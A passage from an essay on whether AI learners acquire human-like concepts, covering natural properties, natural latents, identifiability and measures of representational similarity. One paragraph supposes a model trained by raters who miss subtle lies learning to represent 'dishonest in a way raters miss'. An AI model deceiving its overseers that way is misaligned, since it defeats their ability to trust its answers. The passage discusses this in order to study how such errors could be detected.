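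Lewis argued for natural properties by pointing to their uses elsewhere in philosophy. One of these uses bears on the problem with brevity, that a short description in one language can be long in another. Lewis took the laws of nature to be the regularities in the best overall system of truths, where simplicity is part of what makes a system good. To keep simplicity from depending on the choice of language, he required the system's basic words to stand for natural properties. This also explains why physicists discover laws and properties together. For example, they proposed the "colours" of quarks to state laws about them.

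Another job of natural properties is to settle what words mean. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if our words' meanings only have to make our theories true, almost any assignment of meanings will do. *Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) gives the example of "all cows are mammals", which stays true if "cow" refers to jelly beans and "mammal" to some set that contains all the jelly beans. With enough care, one could reassign every other word to match. Lewis answered that some meanings are more eligible than others, and that natural properties are the most eligible.

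Lewis applied the same idea to thoughts. Suppose that "quadding" two numbers gives their sum unless either is above some very large number, in which case it gives 5. If a pupil has only worked with small numbers, nothing they have done distinguishes adding from quadding. Lewis held that the pupil nevertheless means to add, because adding is the more natural operation and the more natural interpretation is correct unless something counts against it.

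Philosophers disagree about how much of this Lewis believed. Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence Lewis ever held a view often attributed to him, that a word's meaning depends partly on its use and partly on how natural the candidate meanings are. Lewis does propose something like this view in his 1983 article, in answer to Putnam. But he then grants that Putnam's problem may treat language too much as a store of theory, and moves the argument to the contents of thought.

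On either reading, the theory does not ensure that a network will share our concepts. If one of the network's internal states has responded to green things so far, Lewis's principle would have us take it to represent green and not grue. But the principle is a rule for interpreting a thinker, and Lewis denied that it rests on any psychological finding that thinkers take a special interest in natural properties. Behaviour can also overturn the interpretation. If the network began calling blue emeralds "green" in 2050, we would have reason to think that it had meant grue all along, and the theory does not make this less likely to happen.

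Shamik Dasgupta objected in 2018 that Lewis's followers cannot explain why anyone should prefer to reason with natural properties. For each natural property there is a "shmatural" one, related to it as grue is to green. If Lewis's followers reply that good theorising just means theorising in natural terms, a rival community could define "shmgood" theorising in shmatural terms and be just as satisfied with its own theorising. Sider compares this community to people who become more confident with each black raven they see that the next one will not be black, and who call this "reasonable".

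Sider, who defends natural properties, replies that a rival meaning for a word does not always make a question conventional. Whether an "appletini" is a martini is a matter of convention, because English speakers could easily have used "martini" more strictly without changing the word's role. But suppose Mars contained a single atom of lithium, and some people used "lithium" for all lithium except that atom. Whether there was lithium on Mars would still not be a matter of convention. If this defence succeeds, a machine that reasoned with grue-like predicates would be making an objective mistake, though machines might still make it.

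### Clusters and cross-cutting kinds

The philosopher Richard Boyd's theory does give a learner a reason to find the real kinds. Boyd defined a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. Dogs typically have four legs, fur, a bark and a good sense of smell, though a dog that lacks one of these is still a dog. These properties cluster because dogs share ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways. Anyone who recognises an animal as a dog from two or three of them can predict the rest. The Open Encyclopedia contrasts this with "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Knowing that something belongs to this category lets us predict nothing else about it. A system under pressure to predict well will therefore tend to pick up clusters and ignore categories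 like "round and green", whatever its origin.

The theory is less clear about where one kind ends and the next begins. Some mechanisms keep spaniels alike, broader ones keep all dogs alike, and still broader ones keep all mammals alike. Someone has to decide which level matters, and the answer may depend on what they want to predict. The theory also fits poorly with some of the best examples of natural kinds. All electrons have the same mass and charge, but physicists know of no mechanism that keeps the two together.

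John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, concluded that many classifications are real at once, even when they cut across one another. There may be more natural kinds than human categories can capture, in which case different communities could pick out different ones without any of them being wrong. Calling a kind real would still be informative, because this pluralism excludes most logically possible groupings, whose members have no more in common than round and green things do.

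The chemical elements are the best case for a single correct classification. The number of protons in an atom determines nearly all of its chemistry, so any learner would probably need it to get far in chemistry. Even so, a nuclear engineer has to distinguish uranium-235 from uranium-238, which have the same number of protons, because only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions harder cases among substances that exist only because people made them. Rutherfordium, a synthetic element, seems a good candidate for a natural kind, while bismuth germanate, a compound used in particle detectors, is less obviously one.

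People's everyday concept of a substance may also differ from the chemical kind. The Open Encyclopedia describes experiments that Barbara Malt published in 1994, in which adults judged how much H2O various liquids contained and whether each was water. They thought tea and saliva were almost entirely H2O but not water. They counted sewer water and radiator water as water, though they thought these contained much less H2O. Source, location and use evidently also mattered to them. So a machine that had discovered H2O would still lack the ordinary concept of water.

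Biological species leave more room for choice. Biologists can group organisms by whether they interbreed, by ancestry or by their place in an ecosystem, and the results do not always match. They cannot use interbreeding to classify organisms that reproduce without sex, as many microbes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that because species evolve, it is hard to say when a new one has begun. The range of possible groupings fits Dupré's view, since each reflects facts about the organisms. It also suggests how two learners could both be right and still disagree, as when the American students sorted mammals by body form and many of the Itzaj Maya put the tree-dwellers together.

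Chairs can be made of wood, steel or plastic, but people sit on all of them. A learner that knew nothing about people would have little reason to group chairs together. But a category is not arbitrary just because people created it. The Open Encyclopedia gives the example of marriage, which exists only by convention. In many societies, unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, though none of these is part of the definition of "unmarried". Money, a category that includes both banknotes and coins, is a similar case. On Boyd's account, such categories can be real kinds even though they depend on human minds. A machine that never had to predict human behaviour might not form them.

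### Would real kinds give a machine our concepts?

A machine could find real kinds and still end up with concepts unlike ours. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago site about existential risk, suggests that realism might make this more likely. If reality is very different from how people picture it, and capable systems model it more accurately as they improve, their concepts will move away from ours. Quine's account of science has a similar implication, since it describes people themselves leaving their inherited standards behind.

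According to the essay, the answer probably depends on the type of concept. For everyday objects such as dogs and tables, there may be no better way to classify than by the features people already use, so a system that had learned those features would have little reason to replace them. Theoretical concepts are less stable. Physics has replaced its basic concepts since the ancient Greeks, while people still have much the same concept of a dog, and the essay predicts that advanced AI will keep replacing the concepts of physics. Other concepts serve a particular activity. Nobody would treat a piece of wood as a pawn without first having the game of chess, and an AI could invent any number of such concepts for activities that people do not have.

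A realist can reply that better concepts do not always replace older ones. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics because it is accurate enough for bridges and much easier to use than the theories that superseded it. The essay similarly notes that computing a cannonball's path takes far less computation with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics, but adds that this advantage will matter less to more powerful systems. Even a system that no longer needed the older concepts could often work out what they approximated. But this reply only covers concepts that are roughly right. Doctors once explained illness by four bodily fluids called humours, and a machine would need that concept only to understand the people who believed in it.

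Dupré's pluralism makes agreement even harder, because two systems could each learn a good set of kinds with little overlap between the sets. A realist can reply that a capable system could learn both sets and translate between them, as biologists switch between classifying by ancestry and by ecology depending on the question. But a system that can use the human classification when asked might still rely on a different one to plan. People could then talk to it in familiar terms and still misjudge what it will do.

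Moral concepts are a particularly difficult case. Ramidi and Scharp point out that many philosophers deny that words such as "good" and "ought" describe the world at all, while many others think they describe something derived from more basic facts. On either view, goodness is not among Lewis's perfectly natural properties. Non-naturalists believe that moral properties are real but not part of the natural world. According to Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, they must explain how a word like "good" comes to refer to such a property, and why it refers to that property rather than a natural one. Without an explanation of how people's word "good" refers, we could hardly predict whether a machine's word "good" would refer to the same thing.

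Boyd thought that goodness might be a natural cluster. Friendship, health, cooperation and other things that meet human needs tend to support one another, and a machine that studied human life could discover this as it might discover what dogs have in common. Critics can object that human goods also conflict, as freedom and security often do, and that people disagree about which should give way. Another realist reply treats moral categories as social kinds, like money. A machine that learned what people call "good" in order to predict them would have an accurate concept of their opinions, including ones they would later regard as mistaken, but that concept could fall well short of what they meant by the word.

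Lewis's theory might even assign the wrong concept to "good". If a word takes the most natural meaning when several fit, a simple property such as being pleasant has an advantage over the complicated mixture of things that most people care about. People's use of "good" might outweigh this advantage, but Lewis gave no exact rule for balancing use against naturalness.

### What a network's groupings are about

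Even if a person and a network group things the same way, they may not be representing the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why with an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever someone sees a dog. The dog causes the pattern, but so do the light it reflects and the image on the retina, and in poor light a horse sometimes causes it too. If a pattern represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and someone who takes a horse for a dog has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. As with grue, an odd compound concept fits the observed cases at least as well as the ordinary one does.

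In the 1980s, the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed the influential response that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If brains evolved to produce the pattern in response to dogs, then producing it for a horse is an error. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a challenge to this view, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a living person. The copy behaves just as the person would but has no evolutionary history, so the theory implies that its thoughts are not about anything. Neural networks have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren favour a later version of the theory by Nicholas Shea, in which functions can also come from learning and design. On this version, Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. A network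 could acquire content in a similar way.

Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Its supporters compare how two models arrange the same inputs, and find that more capable models arrange them more alike. Landau and Keren argue that these comparisons can show only that the models organise information similarly, not what their states are about or that they have recovered the structure of reality. They accept that one can read the hypothesis more modestly, as a claim about a shared statistical model of the data.

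This objection doesn't weaken the evidence for convergent similarity, because two models can arrange inputs alike whether or not anyone knows what their states represent. The objection matters when people want to rely on the agreement. Suppose human raters reward a model for honest answers but miss some subtle lies. The model might learn to represent honesty, or it might learn to represent "honest, or dishonest in a way that raters miss", which fits its rewards better. A second model trained with the same raters could also learn the latter, and the close match between the two models would not reveal the error. Landau and Keren recommend tracing what the rest of the network does with a state and how this contributes to success or failure at particular tasks. In this example, researchers would need to test the state on lies that the raters had missed.

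Ramidi and Scharp accept that models trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings share a structure, but they reject the claim that this structure represents reality at the most fundamental level. They take no position on whether it is growing, accurate or becoming more accurate. In one of their arguments, they point out that a model of English places "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster", a model of Portuguese does the same with the Portuguese words, and image models arrange pictures of dragons similarly. Dragons do not exist, so they cannot explain the agreement.

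Another argument is based on how we perceive heat. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a warmed hand and hot to a chilled one. Even some statements that sound objective, such as that a day has become "twice as hot", depend on the scale we use. A rise from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 41 to 50. Ramidi and Scharp add that many of our ordinary words might need grue-like definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental.

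These arguments are strong against the claim that a shared structure must reveal the most basic level of reality. They are weaker against a realism like Boyd's, which also counts dogs and money as real. Although dragons do not exist, stories about them do, and those stories follow regular patterns that any reader can learn.

Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is that models agree because people made all the data. When things occur together in human experience, people tend to use the words for them together and photograph them together. Recording equipment also reflects human needs. Ordinary photographs capture only light that humans can see, with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, and are usually taken from about eye level. Image compression discards details people tend not to notice, and audio equipment records the frequencies people can hear. The agreement may therefore come from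 these shared conditions, and Ramidi and Scharp doubt we can assume it would extend to an intelligence from another planet.

They suggest testing this with simulated worlds. Researchers would design a world with a known structure, generate images, sounds and text from it, and check whether models trained separately on each recover that structure. They could then vary the conditions, for example by adding noise to one type of data. They would also know which kinds are real in the simulated world, because they chose them.

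## Mathematical results on when different learners must agree

Experiments in simulated worlds would show whether learners happen to recover a known structure, while some proofs show that any two learners who meet certain conditions must end up with the same variables or the same distances. These proofs are consistent with the ugly duckling theorem, because each one starts from something that gives some features more weight than others. This starting point may be a division of the world into parts, a restriction on how the data were generated, a programming language or a list of events to count. What the proofs imply for humans and AI depends on whether both would have the same starting point.

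### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a learner uses to explain its observations but never observes directly, as a doctor explains a fever and a rash by an infection. Two learners can make exactly the same predictions about their observations using quite different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell prove that, under certain conditions, one learner's latent variable must still be a function of the other's.

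A simplified version of an example from Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) illustrates the conditions. A fair coin chooses a topic, either animals or tools. Someone then writes a random word on that topic on each of two cards, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Call the words X₁ and X₂. The topic T has two properties:

- *Mediation*: once we know T, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) × P(X₂ | T). If the topic is animals, reading "cat" on one card doesn't help us guess the other.
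- *Redundancy*: each part alone determines T, so T = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either card reveals the topic.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. X₁ mediates but isn't redundant, because you can't tell from the second card which word is on the first. A constant is redundant, but conditioning on it leaves the two words correlated, so it doesn't mediate.

Suppose Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, give the same probability to every pair of words, and each use a latent variable that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, if Alice's variable is a natural latent, then Bob's variable determines it. For example, if Alice's variable is the topic, Bob's might be the topic, the first word, or the topic together with yesterday's weather, and the value of any of these is enough to work out the topic.

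The proof is short. Given any value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But by redundancy both equal Alice's variable, which must therefore be independent of itself. If it had probability *p* of taking some value, independence would require *p* = *p* × *p*, so *p* would have to be 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's variable therefore goes with exactly one value of Alice's.

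Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of whatever Bob uses only if hers is a natural latent. The conditions allow Bob to use X₁, since X₁ is a constant once we know it, and a constant is independent of everything. They allow X₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. When Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each variable determines the other, so the two differ only in their labels.

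Real cases rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem still applies when the errors are small. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is only nearly redundant, because an almost fair coin may give different majorities in the two batches. *Natural Latents* measures the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

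Redundancy is still a demanding condition, because even 1,000 flips don't fix a coin's exact bias. A looser form requires only that one part gives as much information about the variable as both parts together. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* set out to prove that whenever a variable meets the looser condition, another variable nearly meets the strict one. One step of the argument was invalid, and a computer-checked proof replaced it a year later, in August 2026. In its original form, the new proof allows the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771, so it is informative only when the looser condition holds almost perfectly.

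The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is a bigger problem for applying the theorem to advanced AI, which may predict better than people do. In the discussion under *Natural Latents*, one reader hoped that an approximate translation would still exist if an AI were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world. The reply was that the theorem doesn't always hold when predictions differ slightly, although a version based on program lengths does. Another reader pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining. Whether someone consented freely may be one of them.

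A function can also exist without being practical to compute. If Bob's variable were a heavily encrypted record of the topic, it would determine the topic, but there might be no practical way to decode it.

### Where the parts come from

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on what the two parts are. To see how much depends on this, suppose two witnesses each report the result of a fair coin toss, and each is independently right 90% of the time. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The information their reports share is

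1 − [0.82 × log₂(1/0.82) + 0.18 × log₂(1/0.18)] ≈ 0.32 bits.

If one witness starts writing 0 for heads instead of 1, this amount stays the same. Relabelling a part on its own never matters.

Suppose we keep the first report but replace the second with a note of whether the two reports differ. This loses no information, because we can reconstruct the second report from the first report and the note. The chance that the reports differ is 18% whatever the first report is, so the two new parts share 0 bits. The coin also no longer mediates between them. If it landed heads, the chance that the reports differ is 10% when the first report is heads and 90% when it is tails. Since the new parts are independent, only a constant can be a natural latent between them.

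The note plays the same role as "matched" did for the birds. On the pond where nearly all the birds were white swans or moorhens, colour and size share about 0.76 bits of information, but colour and "matched" share none. A learner that described each bird by "white" and "matched" would have the same facts as everyone else, but would find no shared information for a natural latent to explain.

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require it. This gives them a reasonable defence of their choice of parts. Each report comes from one person in one place, but nobody can tell whether the reports differ without hearing both. Physical influences have to cross the space between things, so any learner that acts in the world has some reason to divide it by location.

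The defence works well for gases and wheels, but location alone doesn't determine how large the parts should be. One roll of a loaded die gives little evidence of its bias, so *Natural Latents* recommends dividing 1,000 rolls into two halves, each of which gives strong evidence, instead of 1,000 parts. For a concept such as debt, the relevant parts may be promises and expectations, and it is harder to see why every learner would separate those in the same way.

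Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is a related approach that allows many latent variables, each concerned with its own subset of the observations. *Condensation* (Demski 2025) explains it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The goal is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible in total. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, putting the equations in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects saves the clerk from fetching them twice when a visitor asks about both. Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements that come close enough to the lowest conceivable total must approximately correspond.

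Kirchner works through this with three cards instead of two. There are four bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice of word on each card. If each card has its own notebook, a question about the first two cards takes four bits, although three would be enough, because both notebooks record the topic. Putting the topic in a separate one-bit notebook tagged with all three cards reduces this to three bits. If that notebook is tagged with only the last two cards, the first card's notebook must record the topic again, and the question takes four bits.

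For condensation, the privileged choice is the list of questions. Demski warns that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. Kirchner saw the effect of this choice when scoring features from language models. When he treated each position in the opening of a children's story as a separate observation, he found shared information, such as whether the story began "once upon a time". In random 12-token passages from the web (a token is a word or part of one), no method did noticeably better than storing every token separately. Kirchner suggests that dividing the text by grammar might reveal concepts that dividing it by position missed.

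According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective, but the mathematics of condensation also gives conditions under which only one set of variables is correct. Those conditions can fail, because some data have no arrangement that comes near the best conceivable score. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, which limits what we can learn from it about brains and AI systems. Kirchner did not test whether two good arrangements extracted from real networks agree.

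### From being able to translate to using the same concepts

The translation theorem shows that Bob's variable contains Alice's, but it doesn't show that Bob ever uses Alice's. The objections in *Abstractions are not Natural* mostly concern this gap. One compares two learners that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, so only the first will form the concept "blue". The theorem doesn't apply to this pair, because they don't make the same observations. A reader replied that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned to speak using other senses. Redundancy may explain why different senses can lead to the same concept. If every part of a gas reveals its temperature, two learners with thermometers in different corners can both find it. Information about colour is available in fewer places, so a learner without colour vision has fewer ways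 to discover it.

Another objection is that a system with unlimited memory could have a separate instruction for every possible situation and never form a concept. Wentworth repeats the point about efficiency and adds that abstractions that don't match the world are efficient to use but give wrong results, so reasoning that is both efficient and correct must use the natural ones.

*Natural Latents* offers two reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system that can carry only a little information from one part to another will tend to carry the natural latent. It is also the largest variable that every part contains, so a system that must handle missing inputs will tend to track it. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is a theorem about what learners do. According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, a proof would need to show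 that an agent can succeed at its goals only by using a certain set of concepts.

Besides the pixel game, the essay uses honeybees to argue that concepts depend on goals. Bees dance to tell other bees where to find nectar, and people came to understand the dance only because they wanted to and studied it for years. One reader replied that a few levers control the world's long-term conditions, so agents with different long-term goals would all want to control those levers and would need concepts for them. Alex Altair, whose conversation with the essay's writer helped prompt it, suggested that a small change in goals might change an agent's concepts only slightly, and that a large change in concepts might require exponentially different goals. The essay's writer found no existing work that made this precise.

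Wentworth replies that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker agents may use different subsets of it, but he doesn't expect agents to use a continuous range of alternatives. The theorem supports this for any fixed pair of parts, since all natural latents between them are the same variable with different labels. The theorem doesn't show that the possible ways of dividing the world into parts are discrete.

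Each round of the pixel game starts with random pixels. If these are independent, the only natural latent between them is a constant, so the theory gives no reason to expect the players to agree. "Top half" and "outer rim" are useful only because of how the players score points, which shows that a concept can be useful without being a natural latent. Many human concepts may be useful in the same way.

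### What data can reveal about hidden variables

A hidden variable is identifiable if the data determine it, up to a stated class of transformations. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence alone isn't enough to identify the real factors behind data if the factors may combine in any non-linear way. Their result counts against a common hope in machine learning that a network could find those factors by looking for variables that are independent of one another.

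We can illustrate their construction with people's heights and weights. We can describe each person by their percentile for height, and then by their percentile for weight among people of that height. These two numbers are independent, because people of every height are spread evenly over the weight percentiles for that height. We could also start with the percentile for weight and then give the percentile for height among people of that weight. Both descriptions consist of independent variables, and both allow us to recover everyone's exact height and weight. But they give different similarities, because two people of equal weight but different heights match on one coordinate in the second description and usually on neither in the first.

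Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate is supposed to track one factor of variation. Without assumptions about both the learner and the data, no one can tell from the data alone whether a representation is disentangled or thoroughly mixes the factors. Suppose two independent factors each follow the same bell curve, so the data form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new independent factors with the same bell curves.

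Rotation leaves every distance between points unchanged, so it doesn't affect the similarity structure, but other transformations do. For example, if we turn each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the cloud of points looks the same as a whole, but points that were neighbours can end up on opposite sides. The data fit the new coordinates as well as they fit the original ones.

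*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) studies the common factor model, which psychologists use to infer traits from test scores. Even when researchers know the number of hidden variables and have ruled out rotations, the values of those variables are still not uniquely determined. Peeters treats the model as a minimal version of generative neural networks.

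Stronger assumptions give positive results. Some results use data collected under conditions known to differ, such as the same cells observed under different drugs. If the hidden variables respond to the conditions in sufficiently varied ways, the learner can identify them from the changes. Most existing guarantees apply to only one type of model, so *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts do. For example, the wheels and frame of a bicycle constrain each other's appearance more than either constrains the appearance of the tree behind it. This may well be true of many scenes, but the learner has to assume it before seeing the data, and the assumption has to be correct.

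These results help test the claim, made by some defenders of natural abstractions, that a concept with two groups survives any smooth, invertible warp of the data, even if no clusters remain visible. Suppose half the beetles in a collection belong to a species about 10 millimetres long and half to a species about 20 millimetres long. We can stretch and squeeze the scale until the lengths are spread evenly, with no gap in the middle. The information about species still survives, because every beetle in the lower half of the new scale belongs to the smaller species.

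But a single species, with a different stretching of the scale, could produce the same even spread. A learner that saw only the warped lengths could not tell whether there were two groups or one. It might favour two groups because they gave a shorter description, but that choice would depend on its preference for short descriptions. So the claim is true of the information in the data, but not if it means that any learner can recover the groups from the data alone.

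A second measurement can solve the problem. Suppose the larger species also has longer antennae, but antenna length is unrelated to body length within each species. Then short bodies go with short antennae and long bodies with long antennae, however much we stretch each scale separately. Species is now a natural latent between the two measurements. A warp that mixes the measurements can hide it again, as the note about differing reports hid the coin.

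Even when two learners' representations contain the same information, their individual concepts may not match. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "translation", which maps one system's representations onto another's, from "concept consistency", in which the concepts correspond one to one. Training for one did not reliably produce the other. With representations from real models, matching the overall distributions without knowing which items corresponded was not enough to line up individual items, but adding known pairs for as little as 1% of the data was. The natural latents theorem guarantees a translation in one direction, which does not by itself rule out Bob dividing the same information into quite different concepts.

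### Simplicity and the choice of language

Learners could also settle on the same explanation by choosing the simplest one that fits. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Anyone who uses language A can write an interpreter for language B and then run any program written in B. So

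K_A(data) ≤ K_B(data) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on the data. As Demski notes, the constant becomes insignificant as the data grow. An interpreter of 1,000 bits adds only a millionth to a file of a billion bits.

The constant matters more when a learner has to choose between hypotheses, because the choice depends on the difference between their lengths. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial weight. If two languages differ by 100 bits in how they compare two hypotheses, their users start with odds that differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. An observation that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other offsets one bit, so 100 such observations can offset the 100-bit difference. Two learners with different languages will therefore soon agree about hypotheses that keep making different predictions.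 But nothing the miner sees before 2050 can favour "green" over "grue" or the reverse, so until then the odds between them depend only on the miner's language.

The Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a fixed file of Wikipedia text, has to stop entrants from using a language designed to favour one answer. A decompression program that already contained the text could reproduce it from an empty file, so the score has to include the program's length. This prevents cheating only because every program must run on the same kind of computer, and brains and neural networks have no such common standard.

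Demski adds that the shortest program may be an incomprehensible mess rather than anything like a scientific theory, so even learners who found the same program might get no usable concepts from it. Combining simplicity with natural latents avoids part of this problem. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows that the translation proof works almost unchanged with program lengths in place of probabilities. This version helps anyone who doubts that a single probability distribution covers both learners' private variables, but it still has the constant and still requires the parts to be given.

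### Learning from what occurs together

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives three general reasons for models to converge. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks are biased toward simple fits. The argument from tasks is incomplete because any invertible rewriting of a good representation contains the same information, so adding tasks can force a model to keep more information without fixing the distances between items. The distances also depend on how the model reads information out and which forms are simple for it. Networks with similar designs may be alike in these respects while a brain differs.

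Huh and colleagues also give a derivation in which the distances are fixed, and offer it as one concrete candidate for what models converge to. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events. The learner is trained by contrastive learning, which means it learns to tell related pairs of observations from unrelated ones. Here, related pairs occurred close together in time, and unrelated pairs came from random points in the sequence.

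Suppose events *a* and *b* each make up 10% of the sequence. If they were unrelated, they would make up 1% of nearby pairs. If they actually make up 4%, the pair is four times as common among nearby pairs as among random ones. When the learner sees equal numbers of nearby and random pairs, the correct odds that this pair is a nearby one are therefore 4 to 1. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information:

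PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [P(*a* and *b* nearby) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

A pair that occurred nearby a quarter as often as chance would have a PMI of −2.

The idealised learner computes its answer from the dot product of two representations, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. To give the correct odds for every pair, it needs representations *f* such that

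*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = PMI(*a*, *b*) + constant.

Huh and colleagues show that such representations exist if the world is smooth enough. The table of dot products for all pairs, called a kernel, determines the distances. The squared distance between two representations is *f*(*a*) · *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) · *f*(*b*) − 2*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*), so the constant added to every dot product cancels out. Two learners of this kind must therefore agree on every distance, though their representations can differ by a rotation or reflection.

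To extend this to different senses, Huh and colleagues assume that observations map one-to-one to events, so each event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. Two pictures therefore occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and the same is true of two descriptions. A learner that sees only pictures will arrive at the same kernel as one that reads only descriptions. They also report that when colours are arranged by how often they occur together, in either photographs or text, the arrangement roughly matches human perception.

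The weights in this derivation come from frequencies, which are properties of the sequence, not the learner. But both learners must receive the same events with the same frequencies, and use the same window for "nearby". A window of a few seconds links lightning with thunder, and one of several months links swallows with ripe strawberries. A person and a machine that received different events, or linked them over different periods, could therefore disagree even if both learned perfectly.

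Real observations don't map one-to-one to events either. Touch can convey shape but not colour, and it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". A description that covers several events averages over them. Suppose swans and moorhens are equally common, but swans occur near reeds half as often as chance would predict, while moorhens occur there 3.5 times as often. A text that calls both "birds" will put birds near reeds twice as often as chance. The picture learner will place the swan far from the reeds and the moorhen close to them, but the text learner has only one point for both.

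Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version for such cases, in which two representations align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each model. They present this as a starting point and have not proved it. If it is right, a language model should match people least well on things that people perceive but rarely describe.

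## Measuring whether two models share a similarity structure

The proofs concern idealised learners. To study trained models, researchers give two of them the same items and compare the patterns of similarity among the items in each model. This comparison is itself a judgement of similarity, so the problem behind the ugly duckling theorem applies here too. If every predicate of a structure counted equally, any two different structures would be exactly as alike as any other two. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences count, and each of the usual scores reflects a different choice.

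### Three scores

Suppose models A and B each assign a list of numbers to the same *n* items.

*Neighbour overlap*, also known as mutual kNN, is the share of each item's *k* nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. If N_A(*i*) is the set of the *k* items nearest to item *i* in model A, then

overlap = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It takes the dissimilarity of every pair of items in each model and correlates the two resulting lists:

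RSA = correlation(D_A, D_B), where each list D has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries.

Researchers often correlate the ranks of the dissimilarities instead of their sizes.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares tables of dot products. In its linear form, we subtract the average representation from every item, then let K*ᵢⱼ* be the dot product of items *i* and *j* in model A, and L*ᵢⱼ* the same for model B:

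CKA = Σᵢⱼ K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ* / √(Σᵢⱼ K*ᵢⱼ*² × Σᵢⱼ L*ᵢⱼ*²).

The result lies between 0 and 1.

To see how the scores can disagree, suppose model A places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and model B places them at 0, 1 and 9. In both models the first two items are each other's nearest neighbours, and the third item is nearest to the second. Neighbour overlap at *k* = 1 is therefore 1. The three distances are 1, 3 and 2 in model A and 1, 9 and 8 in model B. They come in the same order, so rank-based RSA is also 1, though correlating the distances themselves gives 0.92. For linear CKA, subtracting the averages (and multiplying by 3 to clear the fractions) leaves −4, −1, 5 for model A and −10, −7, 17 for model B. With one number per item, linear CKA is just the square of the ordinary correlation:

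(40 + 7 + 85)² / [(16 + 1 + 25) × (100 + 49 + 289)] = 17,424 / 18,396 ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose model C has the outer items in the same positions as model A but the middle item at 1.6 instead of 1. The middle item's nearest neighbour is then the third item instead of the first.

| Compared with model A (0, 1, 3) | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | Rank-based RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (0, 1, 9) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
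| Model C (0, 1.6, 3) | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Models B and C differ from model A by about the same amount under linear CKA, but model B does not differ from A at all under the other two scores.

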